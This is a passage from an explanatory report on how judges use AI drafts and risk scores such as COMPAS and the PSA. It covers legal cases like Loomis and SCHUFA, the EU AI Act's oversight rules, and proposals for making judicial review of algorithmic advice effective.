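*Silicon Formalism*, by the same two researchers, repeated the exercise with Parker's car accident. It compared 200 runs of GPT-5 with the decisions of 61 federal judges, and then tried other models:

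| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' result is less damning than it looks, partly because they had only 50 minutes and no clerks. In half the versions, the law was a flexible standard about which state had the "most significant relationship" to the case, and Posner and Saran doubt that it allowed only one answer. The judges also applied the damages cap less often than the law required, which suggests some thought the cap was unjust to a badly injured woman.

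The flexible standard doesn't explain everything, however. The other versions used a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In one of these, the rule required the cap and the plaintiff was sympathetic, and only about a third of the judges followed the rule. The rest departed from it, perhaps to do justice as they saw it.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this test can't measure the improvement because those two already had perfect scores. The test was also narrow, with one legal question, facts that a judge had already found, and good briefs from both sides. A court file with contradictory witnesses and a poorly argued motion would be harder, and a summary of it could go wrong in more ways.

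The weaker models' mistakes also matter for courts, because a model can make the same mistake every time. GPT-4.1 was right in every case under the flexible standard and wrong in every case under the fixed rule, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. If many judges used drafts from such a model, they would all start from the same error, whereas judges working alone would tend to make different errors.

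Some models, by contrast, are inconsistent. *Silicon Formalism* cites a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, in which some models changed their answers to as many as half of the legal questions when asked again in identical words. Those models are now old, but a judge who receives one confident draft still cannot tell from the text whether a second run would have favoured the other party.

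### How a draft might influence the judge

None of these experiments gave a sitting judge an AI draft and counted the errors the judge missed. The closest evidence comes from the default judgment experiment, in which law students failed to correct a few of the assistant's mistakes.

There is reason to expect that drafts would influence judges as well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments and studies of court records that found anchoring in judges' decisions, where a judge's answer stays too close to a figure or suggestion they saw first. They also list studies of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view. Much of the anchoring research concerns numbers, such as the length of a prison sentence, so the effect of a full draft could be larger or smaller. A draft's written reasons give the judge something to disagree with, but they also make the suggested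 answer more persuasive.

A Los Angeles judge who spoke anonymously to CalMatters feared that if the Learned Hand tool wrote tentative decisions on petitions from prisoners who say that racial bias affected their conviction or sentence, courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". Two colleagues had explained at a lunch for judges that the tool could one day do this. The company and the court deny having any such plan, though the contract permits it.

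A draft can also anchor a judge to the right answer. A judge inclined to ignore the damages cap might follow the rule after reading a draft by GPT-5, though whether that counts as an improvement depends on how much freedom one thinks judges should have. The same judge could apply the wrong state's law after reading a draft by GPT-4.1. Testing a tool on motions that a court has already decided, as Los Angeles says it is doing, can show how often the drafts agree with the judges' rulings, but not how many of those judges would have ruled differently if they had read the draft first.

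## What the law requires of the judge

A judge who gives a weak score too much weight, or who signs a draft without noticing what it leaves out, may not have broken any rule. American courts have mostly limited what judges may do with a score and left judges to work out for themselves how good the score is. European law places more of the burden on the companies that build the systems, but its main rules for courts do not apply yet.

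### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the three dismissed charges at sentencing.

FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the text of the state Supreme Court's 2016 decision, describes a presentence report that gave the judge COMPAS scores for three kinds of risk. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision)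 and the risk tools.

Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He objected that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the score described a group instead of him, and that COMPAS took his gender into account.

The court rejected all three arguments. On secrecy, it pointed out that Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers, including one that gave his number of arrests as 12. He could correct any wrong answer, and he and the judge had seen the same copy. But a defendant who confirms the 12 arrests still can't find out how much they raised his score or how often people with that score reoffend. Loomis's expert witness had testified that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

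The court held that considering gender made the COMPAS scores more accurate. The two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used gender, because its formula was secret.

### Informing a sentence without determining it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, and setting the conditions of supervision. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the "determinative factor" in the decision about supervision. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

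These limits are hard to apply. Diverting someone from prison is a decision about whether to imprison them, and in a close case any factor can be decisive. Suppose a judge would refuse probation to anyone with more than a 50 per cent risk of reoffending, estimates Loomis's risk at 45 per cent from his record, and raises the estimate to 55 per cent after seeing the score. The score was one factor among several, but without it he would have received probation.

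Loomis's judge later said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court relied on that statement in upholding the sentence. If that were the test in every case, a score would be lawful only when it made no difference. If the judge only had to name other reasons, almost any sentence would be lawful, because nearly every case involves a serious crime or a criminal record that the judge can cite. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. She did not explain how a judge can give a score some weight without relying on it to that extent.

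### The written warnings

The court also required five written cautions to accompany the score. It expected them to help judges "better assess the accuracy" of the score and decide how much weight to give it.

| Caution | What the judge would still need to know |
|---|---|
| The company has withheld how COMPAS weighs the factors | Which facts the score has already counted, and how heavily |
| Scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals | How much people with the same score differ |
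| Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk | Whether that happens here, and by how much |
| The tool uses a national sample, has no completed Wisconsin validation and needs regular updating | How often Wisconsin offenders with each score reoffend |
| COMPAS was developed for corrections staff, not for sentencing | Little; a judge can act on this by using it mainly for treatment and supervision |

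The first four tell the judge to be careful without indicating how careful. Suppose that a tool puts a defendant's risk at 60 per cent and the judge, working separately, puts it at 30. Suppose also that neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If the judge's typical error is *s*₁ and the tool's is *s*₂, the most accurate weighted average gives the tool a weight of

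*s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

If the judge's typical error is 15 points and the tool's is 10, the tool's weight is 225 / 325, or 0.69, and the combined estimate is 51 per cent. If the tool's typical error is 20 points instead, its weight falls to 0.36 and the combined estimate to 41 per cent. A judge who refuses probation above 50 per cent would refuse it in the first case but not in the second. The cautions suggest that the tool's error may be large but give no figure, and judges seldom know their own typical error either.

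The caution about race could even make a judge less accurate. If a given score means the same risk for Black and white defendants, as Northpointe maintained, lowering the estimate for a Black defendant introduces an error. But if biased policing has inflated the arrest records behind the score, a judge who leaves the estimate alone keeps the error that the policing caused. The caution doesn't help the judge tell which is true. Defendants also have a right not to be sentenced on the basis of race.

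The warnings have some use because a defence lawyer can cite them and the court wanted them updated as new research appeared. A Wisconsin validation study could replace the vaguest warning with a number, but the court did not require such a study as a condition of using COMPAS.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give an appeal court something to review. But she reported that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. A trial judge with a full list of cases is unlikely to learn more about how the tool works.

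### Later rulings on disclosure

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, so there is no national rule on what a defendant may see. Lower courts have since reached different results, partly because defendants have asked for different things.

In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas judge used a risk assessment in setting the terms of a man's probation but let him see only a summary. The state's Court of Appeals held that the man was entitled to the full assessment, including the questions and answers, which is roughly the access Loomis already had.

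Access to the formula is harder to get. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), prisoners who had committed their crimes as juveniles sued New York's parole officials. A federal court allowed their expert to examine confidential COMPAS data and models, under an order restricting who else could see them. Unlike a sentencing hearing, this civil lawsuit left time for experts.

Courts have reached different results on defence access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed DNA samples. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court ordered the program's maker to let the defence examine the code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had never seen it. *Pickett* does not give someone in Loomis's position a right to the formula, because DNA software produces evidence of guilt, for which the rules are generally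 stricter than at sentencing.

These cases also show that a court can order disclosure without making a trade secret public, by letting only an expert examine it. This weakens the company's main argument for refusing all disclosure. But the expert then has to explain the findings to the judge, and many defendants can't afford an expert.

### Which court systems the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI, the most strictly regulated category of systems it permits. This category includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. According to *Recital 61*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

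The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives examples of how it would classify particular tools:

| What the system does for the court | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a ruling or its reasoning | Yes |
| Analyses the facts of a case, finds precedents and suggests how they apply | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword or general subject | No |
| Transcribes a hearing | No |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No |
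| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it does not address | No, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |

Keeping a judge involved does not take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. The Learned Hand assistant that Los Angeles judges are testing would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe.

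The exemption for chronologies is questionable. The Commission reasons that the system only organises the material and does not evaluate it, but building a timeline from thousands of pages requires selecting events, so the system can leave things out just as a summary can.

Bail scores are harder to classify. A score that helps a judge apply bail law to a defendant seems to fit the category, and systems that profile people cannot use the exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks. But the Act covers only "AI systems", and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules that people defined. The PSA is a fixed table of points, which suggests the Act would not cover it, although researchers derived the points from data. A separate ban, in force since February 2025, covers predicting from profiling or personality traits alone that a person will commit a crime. It is also debatable how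 far this ban would apply to a score based on criminal records.

Only the EU Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation on these questions. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 will remain non-binding even when final.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the Act's current text on human oversight. A high-risk system must reach its user in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

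- understand its capacities and limitations
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output in any case
- "remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 14 of the Act requires separate verification by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. A single judge may accept a draft ruling without a second person checking it. Some accounts overstate the verification requirement, including *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making*, a law journal article, which states that the Act forbids any decision made solely on AI output without separate human verification.

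The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it for oversight. A court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell those affected that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, a disclosure that the California courts' policies do not generally require. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

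Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. A judge can know about the bias and still miss an error, just as the participants in Green and Chen's experiments saw a score but could not tell how accurate it was. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a judge more than four minutes for each case. The duty is also hard to enforce, because nobody can check whether a judge remained aware of the bias.

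If regulators interpreted Article 14's requirement to understand a system's limits as including error rates for the court's own kinds of cases, European judges would get the figures that the *Loomis* warnings lack. The article itself does not require a local study.

### When the European duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

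If a provider puts a system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the duties do not apply immediately. For systems intended for public authorities, which would include courts, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. The exemption applies to a model of system rather than to each copy, so a court could install an unchanged 2027 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

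The same regulation relaxed a duty that already applied. Organisations using AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

Regulators will also have limited power over judges. myctrl.tools' *Article 74.8* reproduces the rule that supervision must not affect judicial independence or interfere with courts "when acting in their judicial capacity". A regulator can investigate whether a drafting tool meets the requirements, but it can't tell a judge that she followed the tool too readily in a particular case.

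### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law already offers another way to challenge heavy reliance on a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A ruling signed by a judge might seem to fall outside the article, since a human made the decision.

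The EU Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer for the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

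A court that uses a secret formula is in much the same position as the lender. If a judge jailed nearly everyone with a high score because of the score, the *SCHUFA* reasoning would suggest that the score was the decision, even though the judge signed each order. The court would then need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards for the defendant.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court looked at the reasons one judge gave for one sentence, and a judge can satisfy that test by adding a paragraph about the seriousness of the crime. The court in *SCHUFA* instead looked at what usually happened to people with low scores, which is harder to disguise.

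It is also harder to prove, because a judge can agree with a score without being influenced by it. The Dane County commissioner's decisions matched most of the recommendations he had never seen. A defendant would need evidence of what the judge would have done without the score, and few courts collect it. On the published figures, the commissioner would probably not meet the test anyway, since he rejected nearly half of the cash bail recommendations he did see. The test might also encourage judges to depart from a few scores to show independence while following the rest without thought.

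The GDPR does not govern criminal courts when they try or sentence people. Directive 2016/680 covers the use of personal data for preventing and prosecuting crime and carrying out sentences. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The wording is close enough to Article 22 of the GDPR that a court could extend the *SCHUFA* reasoning to it, but *SCHUFA* interpreted only the GDPR. The GDPR does apply to civil courts. Under both laws, the ordinary data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant would normally have to raise the point with a judge.

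In the later case of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the authority or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the court allowed the formula to stay secret and warned judges about the secrecy.

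### India's stricter line

Some Indian courts set stricter limits. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for the state's district courts that forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide on relief, orders or judgments. It permits approved tools for limited tasks, but people must check the results and courts must record each use. Those who break the rules can face disciplinary action. Under this policy, a judge could not lawfully use a bail score, however accurate, to decide whether to release someone.

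D.Y. Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, argued for a similar limit in a speech on 28 November 2026. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports his five tests for AI in courts:

- Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
- Courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
- Litigants learn when a court uses AI in their case.
- The technology reaches people without digital access.
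- Secure systems protect sensitive court data.

In his view, courts should not use a tool that fails any one of his tests, though the tests do not bind any court. The PSA would fail the second test even if it were perfectly calibrated and the judge often overrode it.

Indian bail law offers some support for the second test. Judges there commonly ask whether the accused might flee, tamper with evidence or influence witnesses. A score for missed hearings or new arrests directly measures none of these risks.

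A judge who asks whether someone will flee is making a prediction, with or without a score. If the score is forbidden, the judge still has to guess, and nobody can test that guess for calibration. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' guesses were usually worse than the algorithm's predictions, though the Dane County results are more favorable to Chandrachud's position. A ban therefore makes most sense where judges have good private information and the available scores measure the wrong thing. If it applied to every court, it would sometimes protect defendants from a bad score, but in other cases it would replace a score with a less accurate guess.

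### Suing the judge

In the United States, suing a judge for allegedly leaving a decision to AI is unlikely to succeed. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, claimed that the Nevada judge Mari Parlade had relied wholly on AI to rule in his family court case. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit on 12 August 2026, as Berman (2026) describes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*.

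Judges have immunity from such lawsuits even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. The immunity does not apply if the act was not judicial or if the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling without human thought was not a judicial act and a judge who delegated everything had no jurisdiction. The court replied that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function regardless of how the judge reached it, that the dispute concerned a case before this judge, and that nothing suggested the events took place outside her chambers.

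The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. The court also did not approve of delegation. Its ruling leaves open whether such use of AI would be lawful, as Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out.

Phillips was also an unusually weak plaintiff. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada counted at least ten federal cases that he had brought over alleged misconduct related to state courts, none of them successful. His record illustrates a practical reason for immunity. If alleging AI use were enough to defeat immunity, any losing litigant could force the judge to defend the ruling in a second lawsuit.

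### Appeals and complaints

The main remedy is an appeal. In Wisconsin, an appeal court can overturn a sentence if the judge did not explain the reasoning behind it. That rule would apply to a judge who wrote only "the score is 9", but would be less likely to apply to one who signed a fluent AI draft, because the draft supplies the explanation. If the draft also gets the law and the facts right, the court may have no ground for reversing the sentence, even if no human weighed the case.

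Proving what happened would be difficult because American courts rarely allow anyone to question judges about how they reached a decision, a principle the Supreme Court endorsed in *United States v. Morgan* (1941). A litigant may have to rely on traces in the text, such as an invented case. The errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi orders came to light this way, but a competent draft leaves no such traces. Rules requiring courts to disclose or record their use of AI, like those in Europe and Kerala, would give the litigant some initial evidence.

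The other remedy is a complaint to the body that disciplines judges. For federal judges, the law allows complaints to be dismissed if they directly concern the merits of a ruling, so the complaint has to be about the judge's conduct, such as handing over the decision or failing to supervise staff. Discipline can lead to a reprimand or new working practices, but it does not reverse the ruling, so someone who lost custody of a child because of an unchecked draft would still have to appeal.

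## Proposals for making the judge's review effective

An appeal rarely shows how a judge used an algorithm's advice, so many reformers want to change what happens before and during the decision. Researchers have tested the first two of the six proposals below in experiments, mostly with laypeople, while the other four rest largely on argument.

### Deciding before seeing the score

Under the first proposal, the judge records a provisional decision before seeing the score, then confirms or changes it. This should stop the score from influencing how the judge first reads the case, so that the judge and the algorithm keep making different mistakes.

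In Dane County, the commissioner would get the printout at the end of the hearing instead of the beginning. The lawyers also receive the printout and argue about it, which complicates the change. The county could withhold the scores from them but provide the nine factors in advance, so that the defence could still correct a wrong entry. However, a lawyer could work out the scores from the factors and the published table.

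In Green and Chen's second experiment, people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's estimate did better than people who saw the estimate straight away. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalysed those data and found that the first prediction was at least as close to the outcome as the algorithm's in 66 per cent of cases. It was closer in 36 per cent, and in about a third of those cases the participant made it worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

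Noti and Chen's own experiment suggests that the first answer may also lose its independence over time. Participants who never saw the algorithm's estimates predicted zero risk 10.5 per cent of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their average prediction. The algorithm never predicted zero, and participants who saw its estimate after every case almost never did, even in the predictions they made before seeing it. A judge who has seen thousands of scores may likewise record a provisional decision that the tool has already influenced. Hanson, the Dane County commissioner, noticed that he was getting better at guessing parts of the PSA.

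The proposal takes little time, since the judge only has to tick a box. It would also give the court a record of how often the advice changed a decision, which figures on agreement can't show. But a defence lawyer who learned that the judge first chose release and then switched to cash bail would want to use that on appeal. Judges who expected this might avoid changing their minds, so the court would have to settle in advance who may see the record.

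### Checking a sentence against past cases

A judge could follow the same order at sentencing and check the sentence they have in mind against a model's prediction. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022) built a model that might provide this check. They collected 302 decisions with sentences of up to 14.5 years, deleted the sentence from each text, and trained a linear regression on the remaining words and short phrases. On decisions not used in training, its predictions were wrong by 11.76 months on average.

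For common assault, which carries a maximum of one year in New Zealand, the average error is about as large as the range of possible sentences. The error matters less for the most serious assaults, where the guideline bands run from three to 14 years. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 15 months. A court that queried every sentence more than 30 months from the prediction would then query about 4 in 100 ordinary sentences. It would catch a sentence that was 12 months too long only about one time in nine, so the model could at best pick out extreme sentences.

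It might miss some of those too, because it reads the judge's own written decision, including the legal analysis. The phrase "band 4", for example, refers to a high starting point in the guidelines and raises the predicted sentence. If a judge wrongly put a case in band 4, the model would tend to predict a long sentence and so appear to confirm the mistake. A proper check would need a neutral statement of the facts, written before the judge analysed them.

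A gap between the two figures would also be hard to interpret. The model's "error" is how far its prediction is from the sentence a judge gave, and Rodger and colleagues stress that judges' sentences are inconsistent. They present the model as a proof of concept that is not ready for use. Newer language models might well predict more accurately, but a judge whose sentence differed by 12 months from a better model's prediction still wouldn't know which of the two was out of line.

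Rodger and colleagues also suggest showing the judge similar past cases with their sentences, without any prediction. I think this is more promising for a court, because a judge can read an earlier case and see how it differs from the current one, while a prediction of "34 months" alone gives the judge no reasoning to examine.

The court would still have to trust the software's selection of cases, since the judge would not see the ones it left out. The past sentences can also be biased. Nobody has yet tested whether the comparison makes sentences more consistent.

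### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

The second proposal is to withhold the algorithm's advice in cases where it would probably not help, because people sometimes abandon a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. They may also pay less attention to advice that arrives in every case.

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for the best rule for when to give the commissioner the recommendation. They considered rules based only on the three PSA scores and judged them by how often they led to mistakes about new arrests. The best rule gave the recommendation only when the defendant had a violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. It would have lowered the rate of these mistakes by one percentage point compared with never giving the recommendation, a gain far too small for a trial of this size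 to confirm.

Such a rule would also be awkward in court. A judge could tell from the arrival of a printout alone that the defendant had high scores. Because judges would see only high scores, defendants with low scores would lose a document that their lawyers could have cited.

Noti and Chen's system takes account of the person as well as the case. It uses
a person's first prediction to decide whether to show the algorithm's estimate, which appears only if it is likely to be closer to the outcome than that prediction. They trained the system on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, then recruited 1,096 people online to assess 50 defendants each. A prediction above 30 per cent counted as "high risk".

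| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Performance score | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| After every first prediction | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the system expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The system showed the estimate in 37 per cent of cases and was right about whether to show it 74 per cent of the time. When people saw the estimate after first predicting something else, they switched to exactly that figure in 74 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent when the estimate was always shown. Their performance came close to the algorithm's score of about 0.80. The result in the last row can't be achieved in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how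 much performance could improve with better timing.

False positives fell sharply but false negatives rose, perhaps partly because of the training method. Among defendants with a true risk of 30 per cent, which the algorithm estimates correctly, nothing goes wrong in seven cases out of ten. If a participant says 10 per cent, that answer is closer to the outcome than the algorithm's in those seven cases, so the system learns to withhold the estimate. If the participant says 50 per cent, the algorithm's estimate is closer in the same seven cases, so the system learns to show it. The system therefore tends to correct people who overestimate a moderate risk but not those who underestimate it. A court might welcome this tilt towards release, but it should choose it openly.

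To build such a system for judges, a court would first need a large collection of their provisional decisions, so it would have to adopt the first proposal. It would also know the outcomes only for defendants whom judges had released.

### Written reasons for overrides

Many courts ask judges to explain why they depart from the recommendation. This is meant to discourage overrides based on a passing impression and to give the defence or a higher court reasons to examine.

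Kentucky's experience suggests that judges can meet the requirement to give reasons with a couple of words. Garrett and Monahan propose that a sentencing commission periodically review whether the reasons make sense. They also describe software in Virginia that could offer a menu of common reasons, such as the lack of a suitable local programme or a belief that the offender is riskier than the score suggests. A menu would make it even easier to answer without thinking, but it would at least distinguish judges who distrust the score from judges who have nowhere to send the offender.

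Asking for reasons only when judges depart from the recommendation makes it easier to agree. Suppose a commissioner hears 30 five-minute cases in an afternoon, departs from the recommendation in a quarter of them, and needs two minutes to write each reason. This adds only about 15 minutes in total, but in any one close case, disagreeing takes 40 per cent longer than agreeing and leaves a document that critics can quote if something goes wrong. The extra effort discourages good overrides as well as bad ones.

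No study has isolated this effect. In Kentucky, decisions moved towards the recommendation after the law began to require reasons, but the law changed several other things at the same time. Garrett and Monahan want judges to know that ignoring a risk assessment will bring closer scrutiny, so they would welcome some pressure. Whether they are right depends on how good the recommendations are. Pressure to comply might help in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges made outcomes worse when they overrode the recommendations, but in Dane County it would probably have led to more needless cash bail.

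A legislature can use this pressure deliberately by requiring reasons only for decisions harsher than the recommendation. Kentucky's law worked this way, and Garrett and Monahan discuss a similar rule for judges who deny a low-risk offender a lighter sentence. Such a requirement protects liberty, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate.

The neutral alternative is to require reasons in every case. When a federal appeals court found the bail system of Harris County, Texas, unconstitutional in 2018, it declined to require written reasons because the county would have had to produce 50,000 opinions a year. Full opinions would be a heavy burden, but spending two minutes on reasons in each case would take about 1,700 hours a year, roughly one judge's working year. A court could reduce this by randomly selecting a tenth of all cases after the decision and asking for reasons in those, whether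 or not the judge had followed the advice.

### Reports on a judge's own decisions

Bail judges seldom learn what happened to the people they released, and appeals rarely correct their decisions. Regular reports could show each judge how often they departed from the advice and what followed. Garrett and Monahan argue that such reports may improve judges' performance, but they cite no test with judges. In Green and Chen's experiment, learning the outcome after each case made laypeople's predictions worse. A summary of many cases might avoid that problem by showing rates instead of single outcomes.

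The summary would need many cases. Each judge in the mid-Atlantic city handled about 175 cases a year. At the city's average rates, a judge would detain about 18 people a year against the advice and release about 15 against it. The court could never observe what the 18 detained people would have done if released. If a quarter of people like the 15 released usually miss court or are arrested again, the judge should expect about four failures. Chance alone commonly produces anything from two to five, so an annual ranking of judges by the success of their overrides would mostly reflect luck.

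Reports could more reliably show patterns in the decisions themselves. A court could pool several years of cases and show its judges that, as a group, they become harsher after a released defendant commits a violent crime, or that they detain people for having no telephone.

Comparisons between judges also have to allow for what each judge can order. According to *Assessing Risk* (2019), an article in the journal *Judicature* about the Virginia research, one judge gave the recommended alternative sentence to 7 per cent of low-risk offenders and another gave it to 85 per cent. Some of that difference reflects local funding for treatment services, which judges don't control. A low-risk offender's chance of receiving an alternative without jail rose from 44 per cent in the areas with the fewest services to 71 per cent in those with the most.

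The court also needs staff to compile the data and a rule about who may read the results. An opponent in a judicial election could use "four failures among 15 releases" in an advertisement, and fear of this would give a judge another reason to detain defendants.

### Error rates, local validation and training

Garrett and Monahan want legislatures or public agencies to choose a tool's criteria openly, researchers to have access to its data, and courts to repeat the validation at reasonable intervals. They also want judges to receive training and results they can understand. Their recommendations do not mention error rates by name, but a judge can hardly understand a score without them.

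A clearer report could include figures like Virginia's. Of every 100 drug offenders whom the state's instrument rated low risk, 12 had a new felony conviction within three years of release, compared with 44 of every 100 rated higher risk. For property offenders, the numbers were 19 and 38. A judge who sees only the category "low risk" cannot know that it covers noticeably different risks. A concurring judge in the Iowa case *State v. Guise* objected to courts receiving a tool's conclusions without the statistics needed to interpret them.

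Whether judges would use the context is less certain. Garrett and Monahan report that people react differently to the same risk when they see it as a frequency, a percentage or a category, that judges tend to prefer categories, and that research on graphs is inconclusive. They also describe the criminologist Richard Berk's study of Pennsylvania's parole board, which began receiving machine learning forecasts in 2013, along with information about their reliability. The proportions of prisoners released stayed roughly the same. The board may still have changed which prisoners it released, but the result gives little reason to expect that printing an error rate will change decisions much.

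Local validation matters because pretrial tools perform very differently depending on how they are built and where they are used, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). But it is slow, because it requires many outcomes. If about 30 per cent of people with a certain score miss court, a county needs outcomes for roughly 320 released people with that score to know the rate to within five percentage points. A small county could take years to collect them for a rare score. By then the rate may have changed, for instance because the county started sending text reminders and fewer people missed court.

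Training is cheaper, and Virginia's judges had received almost none. The Judicial Council of California (2017) proposed a standard for courts that covered the proper uses of risk assessments at sentencing, their limits, their validation and the education of judges. The federal First Step Act of 2018 went further for prison staff, requiring continuing training and regular audits of how they use the scores. A course for bail judges could have them estimate risks in old cases and then compare their estimates with the true rates. Garrett and Monahan cite no study showing that training makes judges better at spotting a wrong score.

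### Assessing a tool before adopting it

The last proposal moves the main review from the individual hearing to the decision to buy the tool. A committee with six months might discover that the tool predicts poorly in the county, which a judge can't do in five minutes.

The most detailed recent plan is *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a framework from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation. A former chief justice of Texas chairs the task force, and Microsoft helped fund the work. The framework has five phases, in which an agency defines the problem, classifies the tool's risks and benefits, negotiates the contract, introduces the tool with safeguards, and reassesses it at least once a year. Experts independent of both the vendor and the agency must validate any tool that could cause wrongful detention.

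The framework's first phase might have mattered most in Dane County, because it requires adopters to explain why a solution without AI would not work as well. If the problem was missed hearings, the county would have had to compare the PSA with text reminders before adopting it. The framework also defines meaningful human oversight as requiring sufficient time, training, access to information, authority to override, documentation and accountability. A county applying this definition would have to consider whether three to seven minutes a case is enough.

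Nobody has yet shown that the framework helps agencies make better choices. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies it to hypothetical uses by police, public defenders and prisons, but not by a court. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that courts and other agencies lack the technical expertise to evaluate these tools rigorously, while vendors market directly to the people who would use them. The framework leaves open whether states should set up shared review bodies for smaller agencies.

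Staff can also use some tools without the court buying them, as the New Jersey intern did when using ChatGPT for research. The framework recommends a separate policy for such general-purpose tools, but the policy only works if staff follow it.

### The case against a judge in the loop

All six proposals assume that a judge can supervise an algorithm if the court arranges the work properly. Some legal scholars doubt this, arguing that combining a human and a machine does not cancel out their weaknesses. Courts are most tempted to use software for tasks that people do badly, such as estimating probabilities, and people find it hardest to notice the software's mistakes in those same tasks.

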